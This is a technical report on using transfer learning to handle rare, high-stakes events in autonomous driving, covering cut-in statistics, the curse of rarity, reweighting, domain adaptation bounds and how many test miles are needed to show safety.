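# Transfer learning for rare, high-stakes events in autonomous driving

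## Driving models, rare events and transfer learning

Transfer learning means taking a model trained on one task or dataset and adapting it to another for which there is little data. In autonomous driving, recordings of ordinary traffic are plentiful, but there are few of the long tail, the many situations that are each very rare but together account for much of the risk. A fleet of test cars can record millions of hours of following other cars and turning at green lights, yet hardly ever meet a mattress falling off a van. Developers therefore train a model on common driving first and then try to adapt it to rare situations. How safe this makes a car depends on how well the training on common driving carries over, which is hard to measure because the situations that matter happen so seldom.

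### What a driving system does

A driving system has to perceive, predict and plan. Perception turns camera images, and on many cars also radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, into a description of the surroundings, such as where a lorry and a cyclist are and whether the light ahead is red. Prediction estimates where the lorry and the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an older, modular design in which each of these steps is a separate piece of software with a fixed interface to the next. Engineers can easily trace a bad path back to a missed cyclist or a wrong forecast, and they can replace one part without touching the others. The design's weakness is that people have to foresee unusual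 cases and write rules for them, and the number of such cases is practically unlimited.

An end-to-end driving model is one neural network that turns sensor input into a planned path. Developers train the whole network at once, using errors in the final path to adjust every layer. In principle, the network can then retain whatever matters for driving, including things nobody defined a category for. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded and notes that such systems can have internal structure, and that they are end-to-end because training couples all the parts around the final driving behaviour.

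Companies disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building them, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tried the same tools and found the safeguards insufficient. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end network arrives at a decision. Waymo's cars therefore have a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo is a party to this dispute, and its post includes no measurements comparing the two designs.

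Most end-to-end models begin by imitating human drivers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $o_i$ is what the sensors recorded at one moment, $y_i$ is what the human driver did next, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the model's output and $L$ measures the difference. This is an average. If ten examples out of ten million show a police officer overruling a traffic light, they supply a millionth of the terms, and a model can bring the average very low while getting all ten wrong. Developers commonly add a second stage for this reason. It uses odd cases from the fleet and artificial ones from simulation, and it rewards safe outcomes where the first stage rewarded resemblance to a human. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this stage to push models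 past human safety in the long tail, though their case rests on what the training optimises and they name reward design and the realism of simulation as limits.

A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe scenes and answer questions about them, adds knowledge from outside driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be clear enough to drive past, but a model with general knowledge about fires can supply the reason to turn around. Waymo built its version by fine-tuning Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, on driving data. Waymo also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone, so they give hints to a faster network that does the moment-to-moment driving.

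### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare event" covers at least three different things in this field, and a method that helps with one may do nothing for another.

A fallen scooter in the road is a rare, unfamiliar object in an otherwise normal street scene. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) calls this a semantic corner case and distinguishes it from changes such as fog or darkness, which affect the whole image while its contents stay familiar. Those changes are examples of domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fog may be common in the places where it causes problems.

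A rare driving situation can consist entirely of common elements. Officers, cars and red lights all appear often in traffic recordings, but an officer waving cars through a red light, so that the gesture overrides the signal, is rare. A situation can also be rare without being strange. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking occurring together, each of which a driver might meet any week. A detector that examines single images will miss many of these situations, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) accordingly ranks cases that unfold over a sequence of images as the hardest to detect.

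A crash is a rare outcome. It may follow from a rare object or a rare situation, but it may also follow from something that happens every few minutes, and then there is no unfamiliar content for a model to recognise. Broad training on images and text could plausibly help with the scooter, since the internet has plenty of pictures of scooters lying on their sides, and it could help with the officer too. It is much less obvious how it would help a car brake half a second sooner. Examples of rare objects, situations and outcomes are all scarce, and Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the resulting difficulty for learning the curse of rarity.

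### A common situation with a rare outcome

A cut-in is a lane change in which a car moves into the space ahead of another car in the target lane. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024) describes cut-ins as frequent in traffic. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) counted 403,581 lane changes in front of 98 instrumented cars in a Michigan recording programme. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) gives the distance behind the same count as over 2 million miles, which works out to about one lane change every five miles. The gap between the two cars was closing in 43% of these lane changes.

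By contrast, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the United States had about one police-reported crash of any kind per 530,000 miles driven in 2013. A car therefore meets roughly 100,000 of these lane changes for every police-reported crash. Lane changes cause between 240,000 and 610,000 of the several million crashes each year, so the odds that a single lane change causes a crash are on the order of one in a million. This estimate is rough because it compares one region's lane changes with national crash counts and omits unreported minor collisions.

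*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replays one real cut-in ahead of a Waymo car. The other driver begins the lane change 12 m ahead of the Waymo car and moving faster than it, but then starts to brake. When the other car crosses the lane boundary, the gap is 7.6 m and the Waymo car is closing at 3.0 m/s. By the end of the merge, the gap is 5.0 m and the closing speed is 4.4 m/s, so the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) has dropped to 1.1 seconds. The Waymo car slows, and three seconds later the gap is steady at 5.5 m.

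The braking required depended heavily on how soon the car responded, even with the same objects and the same manoeuvre. To lose a closing speed $v$ within a gap $d$, a car needs a deceleration of at least $v^2/2d$. If the car in front holds its speed after the merge, braking at once takes 1.9 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. Half a second later, the gap is down to 2.8 m and the car needs 3.5 m/s². After a full second, the gap is 0.6 m and the car needs 16 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on dry asphalt.

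This event was a near miss, meaning a safety-critical event (one that becomes a crash unless somebody reacts correctly) that ended without a crash. Most cut-ins are not near misses. Alhuraish and colleagues found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, and in 91.4% of them the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. (They present the replayed case as representative, and its gap of 7.6 m matches the median, but it belongs to the small minority in which the gap was closing.) A model that imitates drivers in such data gets thousands of examples in which easing off slightly was enough, and very few in which it was not. The driver's response matters so much that UN Regulation 157, a rule for approving automated driving systems, contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* explains that these models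 are used to decide whether a human could have prevented a given crash.

### Forms of transfer learning

Fine-tuning is the simplest form of transfer learning. Developers take a pre-trained model, which has already been through a large initial training run, and train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, often changing only some of its layers. For example, they might train a general driving model further on a few thousand clips of roadworks.

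LoRA reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning by freezing the original model and training small added matrices. It replaces a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the added matrices have 0.8% as many parameters as $W$. A developer could keep a separate set of these matrices for police officers' hand signals without changing the underlying vision-language model.

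Domain adaptation handles cases where the data change but the task stays the same, such as when a model trained in sunny Arizona has to drive in snow. Simulation-to-road transfer is the special case in which the training data come from a simulator. Simulated scenes are cheap to produce and come with perfect labels, but they do not look quite like camera images. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes two ways researchers have tried to reduce this difference. Some make simulated images look real before training, and others convert the real camera stream into the simulator's style while the car drives.

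Few-shot learning adapts a model using a handful of examples, such as twenty clips of an officer directing traffic. Meta-learning prepares a model for this by training it on many small tasks, such as the junction layouts of many different cities, so that it needs only a few examples of the next one. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines continual learning as adapting a model to one target after another without forgetting the earlier ones. For example, a model that learns to handle snow in December should still handle the roadworks it learned in June. Losing that earlier ability is called catastrophic forgetting.

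In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to sharp turns at junctions, which the system was not designed to handle. They froze the part that processes images and trained the layers behind it, 5% of the parameters, in two stages. The first stage used recorded drives. In the second, the model drove in a simulator while a teacher program labelled the positions it reached with the correct path, and they trained the model on those examples. The share of turns it completed rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. In two other simulators, where they did no training, it rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. *Lao Siji* (2026), which examines an adaptation of the same model, attributes the gain mainly to the examples in which the car corrects its own drift.

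The skill did transfer, at least from one simulator to another, but the follow-up was less encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained the model further on examples of a car returning to its line after being deliberately pushed off it. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control version trained for equally long without new data. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control in any of the three simulators. Turns are a routine part of driving, so these results don't settle how a model would handle rare events such as encounters with officers or burning vehicles. They do show that a model can learn to correct the specific error its developers chose without improving at a related task.

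### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Suppose a developer wants to use the Waymo cut-in as a test. In an open-loop test, the model receives the recorded sensor data up to the end of the merge and outputs a path for the next few seconds. A program then scores that path against the rest of the recording, which stays the same whatever the model planned.

Suppose the recorded car brakes immediately at 1.9 m/s², and the model's plan brakes equally hard but half a second later. After one second, the planned position is about 0.7 m ahead of the recorded one. A distance-based score would give this plan the same error as one that ended 0.7 m behind the recorded position, where the car is safer.

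In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the late braking. The gap shrinks to 2.8 m, and the next camera image shows a bumper closer than anything in the recording. The model has to plan again from there and now needs nearly twice the deceleration. If its training data include few drives that pass through such a position, the second plan may well be worse than the first. An open-loop test cannot detect small errors compounding in this way.

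Gao and colleagues tested four leading models whose plans succeed on 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores short plans from recorded scenes. When the same models drove a simulated car in closed loop, they completed only 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient. Small heading errors explain part of this gap. In 71 failed turns, the researchers rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, typically a degree or two, before the car carried it out, and the car then completed 36 of the turns cleanly. When they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, it completed three.

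Open-loop scores can still be informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found no significant relation between distance error and closed-loop driving across seven models. The PDM Score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score, though across only eight models. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which leaves little difference to rank. The closed-loop score also rewards finishing a route as well as avoiding trouble, so a high correlation with it is weak evidence about how a model handles a one-in-a-million cut-in.

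Closed-loop tests add the difficulty of deciding what the other car does. It can follow its recorded path, as in *DriveE2E* (2025), but then it will merge on schedule even if the tested car has pulled up alongside. An algorithm can control it instead, but may produce behaviour that no human driver would show. The dangerous encounter may also never happen. If the tested car slows as soon as its neighbour starts to drift, the neighbour merges 20 m ahead and nobody has to react. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes continually adjusting the timing, routes and roles of the surrounding cars so that the intended encounter stays possible. It also proposes separate scores for whether the encounter happened and how the tested car behaved. Without separate scores, the merge at 20 m would be recorded as a dangerous cut-in that the model handled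 safely.

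## The theory of learning from rare events

If one lane change in a million causes a crash, a model gets almost no examples of such crashes to learn from. Liu and Feng proved a theorem about how this scarcity affects training. A model that already drives well in common traffic only partly meets the theorem's conditions, so those conditions matter as much as the result.

### The curse of rarity

Training changes a network's parameters $\theta$ in small steps to raise the average of an objective $f_\theta(X)$, where the examples $X$ come from a distribution $P$, such as all the driving a fleet does. The gradient $\mu$ of that average gives the direction of each step. Nobody can compute it over all driving, so the training program estimates it from a batch of $n$ examples:

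$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad Y_i = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(X_i)$$

Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal events $A$ and critical events $B$. They then define a second estimator, which replaces the contribution of every normal event with zero:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, I_B(X_i)$$

Here $I_B$ is 1 for a critical event and 0 for a normal one. Theorem 1 requires that normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, $E_P[Y \, I_A(X)] = 0$. Single normal examples may still push the parameters one way or another, as long as the pushes cancel out. Three results follow:

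1. Both estimators are correct on average: $E_P[\tilde\mu] = E_P[\hat\mu] = \mu$.
2. Leaving out the normal events never increases the variance, the scatter of the estimate from batch to batch. For each parameter $k$, $\sigma^2(\tilde\mu^{(k)}) \ge \sigma^2(\hat\mu^{(k)})$.
3. If gradients are about as large on normal events as on critical ones, then $\sigma^2(\tilde\mu^{(k)}) \ge 10^r \, \sigma^2(\hat\mu^{(k)})$, where $r = -\log_{10} P(B)$ is the rarity of the critical events.

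Liu and Feng describe the growth in variance as exponential in $r$. Because $r$ is a logarithm, with $10^r = 1/P(B)$, making the critical events ten times rarer makes the minimum ratio only ten times larger.

For the lane change that causes a crash once in a million times, $r = 6$, and the ordinary estimator has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one. Suppose that, for some parameter, every critical event gives a gradient of 1 and every normal event gives +1 or −1 at random. The true average gradient is $10^{-6}$. The average over $n$ examples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes $n = 10^{12}$ examples to reduce this to the size of the true average. If the normal events are set to zero, the standard deviation is $10^{-3}/\sqrt{n}$, and $n = 10^6$ is enough. Filtering reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of a million, but a developer still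 has to collect about a million lane changes to find one critical event.

If events that happen once in a thousand lane changes carried the same information, $r$ would be 3. The minimum variance ratio would fall to a thousand, and the number of examples needed would fall to $10^6$ without filtering and $10^3$ with it. Near misses are the obvious candidates for such events. In a 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng argue that $B$ has to include near misses anyway, because the gradient depends on comparing crashes with cases in which the car avoided one. The theorem doesn't guarantee the gain, which comes only if the behaviour that resolves a near miss also prevents crashes. Experiments on near-miss training would have to test whether it does.

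The data also has to be sorted into $A$ and $B$, which Liu and Feng acknowledge is difficult. Even a recording of a crash may contain nothing critical until another driver starts a dangerous manoeuvre. Their own dense reinforcement learning method trains only on critical states, but its sorting problem is narrower because the method is for testing cars.

### When ordinary driving contributes nothing

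Liu and Feng's example of their condition also comes from testing. They train simulated traffic to behave dangerously around a tested car, and uneventful driving contains no information about how to do that. They add that the condition need not hold exactly, provided normal events contribute far less than critical ones. The condition clearly fails for a new network learning to drive, since the network learns from ordinary traffic how to stay in its lane.

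Liu and Feng do not consider a driving model already trained on common traffic, so the following is this report's own analysis. If pre-training used only ordinary traffic and reached a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient over that traffic is zero and Theorem 1's condition holds. If the pre-training data also included a few rare events, only the total gradient has to be zero at the minimum. When the rare events still contribute a nonzero gradient, the ordinary events contribute an equal and opposite one, so neither contribution is much smaller than the other. Dropping the ordinary data then changes the objective to give rare events more weight, which a developer may want but Theorem 1 doesn't justify.

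Pre-training should also reduce the variance penalty. Liu and Feng expect gradients of similar size on $A$ and $B$ mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. If the model has since learned common traffic so well that its gradients there are a hundred times smaller than on critical events, the ratio at $r = 6$ drops from a million to about a hundred.

Forgetting enters with the first step of fine-tuning. The gradient over ordinary traffic was zero at one setting of the parameters, $\theta_0$. Once fine-tuning has moved the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on ordinary traffic is approximately

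$$L_A(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx L_A(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ describes how sharply that loss curves around the minimum. Its gradient is now $H\delta$, which would pull the model back towards good ordinary driving, and the filtered estimator leaves exactly this term out. The damage can be tiny and still cancel the benefit. Suppose a model fails every time in a one-in-a-million situation, and fine-tuning cures that completely but adds two failures per million ordinary encounters. The model now fails twice as often as before. Keeping some ordinary data in each batch restores the pull, at the price of some of the variance that filtering removed. How much a fine-tuned model really forgets has to be measured.

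The gradient from critical events can vanish too. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a vision-language model on questions about driving scenes by drawing eight answers to each question and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. A question contributes no gradient when all eight answers are right, as Theorem 1 requires of normal events, but also when all eight are wrong, so the hardest scenes drop out along with the easiest. By the end of 500 training steps, the eight scores were equal for 100% of questions. The paper proposes either continuous rewards or a larger weight on questions about hazards. Continuous rewards could help, but a larger weight could not restore the gradient, because it multiplies all eight scores by the same factor and leaves them equal.

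### Resampling and reweighting

A developer can also keep all the data and change the balance between common and rare examples. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) distinguishes resampling, which changes how often the training program draws each example, from reweighting, which changes how strongly each example affects the update. A developer could draw clips of police officers a thousand times as often, or multiply their loss by a thousand.

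Liu and Feng consider such methods inadequate. They say that the imbalance in safety-critical perception is often more than $10^6$ to 1, while existing methods usually handle less than $10^3$. Both numbers are uncertain. For the $10^6$ they cite an analysis of crash rates per mile, not a count of labelled objects. The $10^3$ is close to the upper end of the usual benchmarks. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) lists image classification datasets whose largest class has between 10 and 996 times as many examples as the smallest. The $10^3$ may therefore be the highest imbalance researchers have tested, rather than the point where the methods stop working.

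There are still good theoretical reasons to expect detectors to miss rare events. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) treats imbalance as a transfer problem in which the training data are lopsided and the developer wants good performance on a balanced mixture. In one of its examples, a detector uses a single measurement that follows one bell curve for ordinary events and another for rare ones. Suppose the centres of the curves are four standard deviations apart. If both kinds of event are equally common, the detector with the fewest errors misses 2.3% of the rare ones. Under the paper's formula, it misses 39% when ordinary events outnumber rare ones by a thousand to one, and 93% at a million to one. This happens even though the detector uses the exact curves, because "ordinary" is almost always the better guess.

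Training for a balanced mixture brings the miss rate back down to 2.3%. But the detector then raises false alarms on 2.3% of ordinary events. If ordinary events outnumber rare ones a million to one, that is about 23,000 false alarms for every real event, and each could make a car brake hard for no reason. Rebalancing can reduce misses or false alarms only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a measurement that better separates rare events from ordinary ones.

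Repeating examples also adds little information. Xia and Klusowski show that random oversampling, which copies the rare examples until the classes balance, behaves like having twice as many real ones, up to logarithmic factors, however many copies the developer makes. The error bound for SMOTE, a popular method that perturbs rare examples to create new ones, has an extra term of order $N_1^{-1/d}$, where $N_1$ is the number of rare examples and $d$ is the number of measurements in each. Even with $d = 100$, far fewer measurements than a camera image has, going from ten examples to a thousand lowers this term only from 0.98 to 0.93.

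Reweighting can also lose its effect when large networks are trained for a long time. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights mattered early on, but after enough passes through the data their effect disappeared for most ratios. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. Some forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its data, restored part of the effect. A network large enough to fit every training example can reduce its error on one without increasing its error on another, so their relative weights stop mattering. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding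 Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that a broad family of reweighting methods gives such networks nearly the same result as ordinary training.

Reweighting lets a network learn rare classes earlier in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two common digits and 10 of each of two rare ones. With ordinary training, the network separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all four together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, rare classes take longer to tell apart than common ones by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance, which would be a thousand if common examples outnumbered rare ones by a million to one. This suggests that reweighting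 is more useful in a large pre-training run that passes over each clip a few times than in fine-tuning that repeats a small set until the model fits it perfectly.

*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline* uses a cautious variant that freezes the feature-extraction layers and rebalances only the final classifier. Freezing those layers protects the features learned from common data, but the variant can't help if those features don't separate a rare situation from an ordinary one.

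### A bound on what transfers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how badly a classifier $h$ can do in a target domain $T$ after training in a source domain $S$. With enough unlabelled data that sampling error is negligible, their answer is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

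A classifier's error rate in the target domain is at most its error rate in the source domain, plus half the divergence between the domains, plus $\lambda$, the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single available classifier can achieve. The divergence, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how much the rate at which two available classifiers disagree can differ between the domains. Developers can approximate it by training another classifier to tell source examples from target examples. Most later bounds have a similar structure, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

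Suppose the source is common driving, where the model's error rate is 0.1%, and the target is scenes with burning vehicles. A classifier can tell these scenes from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, so the divergence is close to 2. The bound on the target error rate is then about 100.1%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The bound is much smaller if the target is all driving, including scenes with burning vehicles. If those scenes make up a millionth of the target, half the divergence is at most a millionth, but a model could satisfy the bound and still fail in every scene with a burning vehicle.

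Estimating the term $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier. For a situation nobody has recorded, developers also lack the unlabelled examples needed to estimate the divergence. Even a small $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the right rule from the source data. Suppose the source recordings contain no police officers. "Stop at red" and "stop at red unless an officer waves you through" then have identical error rates on those recordings. The second rule is right in both domains, so $\lambda$ is zero, but the source data provides no basis for choosing it over the first.

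Some adaptation methods try to shrink the divergence by training a network to produce similar features in both domains. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best joint error was much higher on features from one such method than on features from an ordinary pre-trained network. For instance, a network that made foggy and clear images indistinguishable by discarding faint outlines could also discard the outline of a pedestrian.

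The theory is more useful as a guide to mixing data. Ben-David and colleagues weight target error by $\alpha$ and source error by $1 - \alpha$, then calculate the $\alpha$ that minimizes the bound. In experiments on product reviews, that value also gave low test error. Past a certain number of target examples, source data only do harm. For a classifier of complexity 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, this threshold was about 3,130 examples. The threshold is proportional to complexity, so a network of complexity 100 million, at the same divergence, would need about 200 million rare examples before common driving data became useless. No developer has that many clips of burning vehicles, which is a theoretical reason to keep common data in the mixture, in addition to preventing forgetting.

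### Whether more data will be enough

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that collecting more data from growing fleets is far too slow a way to cover the long tail of rare events. They assume that error falls in proportion to $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is about 0.1. Reducing the error from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ would then take $10^{40}$ times as much data. They write for Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and the post promotes one of its tools, so it is best read as the company's position.

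That figure depends almost entirely on the exponent. Mobileye takes it from the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, but the published Chinchilla fit has a data exponent nearer 0.3, which would reduce the factor to roughly $10^{13}$. That is still far too large for collecting the data to be practical. The Chinchilla law also describes how well models predict text, and applying it to a driving model's failure rate is an assumption.

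In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, a companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive slow scaling from a small artificial network. In their construction, 90% of examples are common and have two equally correct answers, as when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side. The training label is one of the two at random, so these examples keep producing noisy gradients even after the network has learned them perfectly. The rest are rare cases with one correct answer each. After $T$ steps, a case with probability $p$ has supplied a signal of about $pT$, while the noise has grown to about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The signal overtakes the noise only when

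$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

This is the same $1/p^2$ that gave $10^{12}$ examples for the one-in-a-million lane change, and it has the same cause.

The probabilities of the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most frequent case has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. The network needs a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-2\beta/(\beta-1)}$ to reduce the total error to $\epsilon$. Halving the error takes 16 times as many steps if $\beta = 2$ and 1,024 times as many if $\beta = 1.25$. The second value reproduces the exponent of 0.1, but the post does not report a measured $\beta$ for driving. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) independently explains scaling laws as gradual progress from frequent patterns to the rare ones in a Zipf tail, which supports the general picture but not Mobileye's exponent.

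A more serious limitation is that the correct answers to the rare cases are arbitrary in this construction, so learning what to do about a fallen motorcyclist does not help the network with a fallen cyclist. Transfer learning relies on this kind of help, so the derivation leaves out the main thing that could make the tail easier to learn.

Mobileye's remedy is to train on the worst scenario instead of the average one:

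$$\min_\theta \max_{s} \; E_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a scenario described in words, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and $G(s)$ gives many recorded or generated variations of it. A vision-language system called Meteor examines the driving model's failures, proposes scenarios that might explain them, and checks whether each failure recurs across the variations. In Liu and Feng's terms, Meteor automates the search for $B$. The approach covers only failures that Meteor can describe, and the post gives no figures for how much the approach improves driving.

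Other developers reply that a model doesn't have to learn the tail from driving data at all. Tech Brew (2026) quotes the view that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that can reason about how people and the world behave needs far fewer. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they list general-purpose language and vision-language models among possible remedies. They warn, though, that these models can still hallucinate. Even Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that pre-trained models reduce the noise problem, so the disagreement is over how much of the tail pre-training covers.

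Mobileye's formula implies that if general images and text make the relevant features of burning vehicles a hundred times more frequent in training than driving data alone would, the number of steps needed falls by a factor of roughly ten thousand. General pre-training offers little help with the timing of braking in a close cut-in, so the number of steps may still scale with $1/p^2$ there, unless developers can supply the missing examples from near misses or simulation.

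## How much testing a rare failure rate requires

Near misses and simulation may supply training examples that ordinary driving lacks, but developers still have to measure how often the trained model fails. The rarer the failures, the more testing this takes, even if the model never fails during the test.

### A clean record

Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. A trial could be a mile, a trip or a test scenario. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

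$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small. If $p$ were above $3/n$, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence bound, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety.

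The website Understanding Robots applied similar reasoning to robotaxis in October 2026, after its writer took five almost flawless rides. Even 100 flawless rides would reveal little, since human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. By the rule of three, 100 clean rides are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes three million clean trials.

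*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applies the calculation to fatal crashes. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a system's rate is no higher takes $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates a nearly identical rate of 1.10 for 2025. Waymo's fleet has now driven a distance similar to those 275 million miles without drivers, but only by operating a large commercial service, and ideally the evidence would come before such a service.

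A system is unlikely to drive 275 million miles without a death unless it is much safer than human drivers. At half the human death rate, its chance of doing so is only 22%. If one death occurs, the distance needed to establish the same bound on the death rate rises to about 435 million miles.

### Estimating a rate and showing an improvement

Estimating the failure rate, rather than only setting an upper bound on it, requires enough deaths to limit random error. If a test produces $x$ deaths, the standard deviation of that count is about $\sqrt{x}$, so the 95% margin of error is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a fraction of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

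To show that a system's death rate $\lambda_1$ is lower than the human rate $\lambda_0$, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n = \lambda_1 \left(\frac{z_{\text{conf}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where $z_{\text{conf}} = 1.645$ for 95% confidence, and $z_{\text{power}}$ depends on how likely the test should be to detect a real improvement. For a system that is 20% safer, the answer is 5 billion miles if a 50% chance of detecting the improvement is acceptable ($z_{\text{power}} = 0$), and 11 billion for an 80% chance ($z_{\text{power}} = 0.842$). Because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths and need far less driving:

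| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

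*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these approximate crash counts with a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts. The objection matters little for the figures in the billions, which all correspond to at least 43 deaths, but it would matter a great deal for a fleet with two or three deaths.

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they treat the human failure rate as known and fixed. But the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and police records miss many injuries and minor crashes. The calculations are also valid only if the vehicle's failure rate stays constant, and a software update can change it partway through testing.

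### Pass rates on a few hundred scenarios

Scenario tests produce failures much faster because they consist of difficult situations. If a model fails a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent scenarios, the standard error of that fraction is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios. The rate is 3.4%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.8% to 5.0%.

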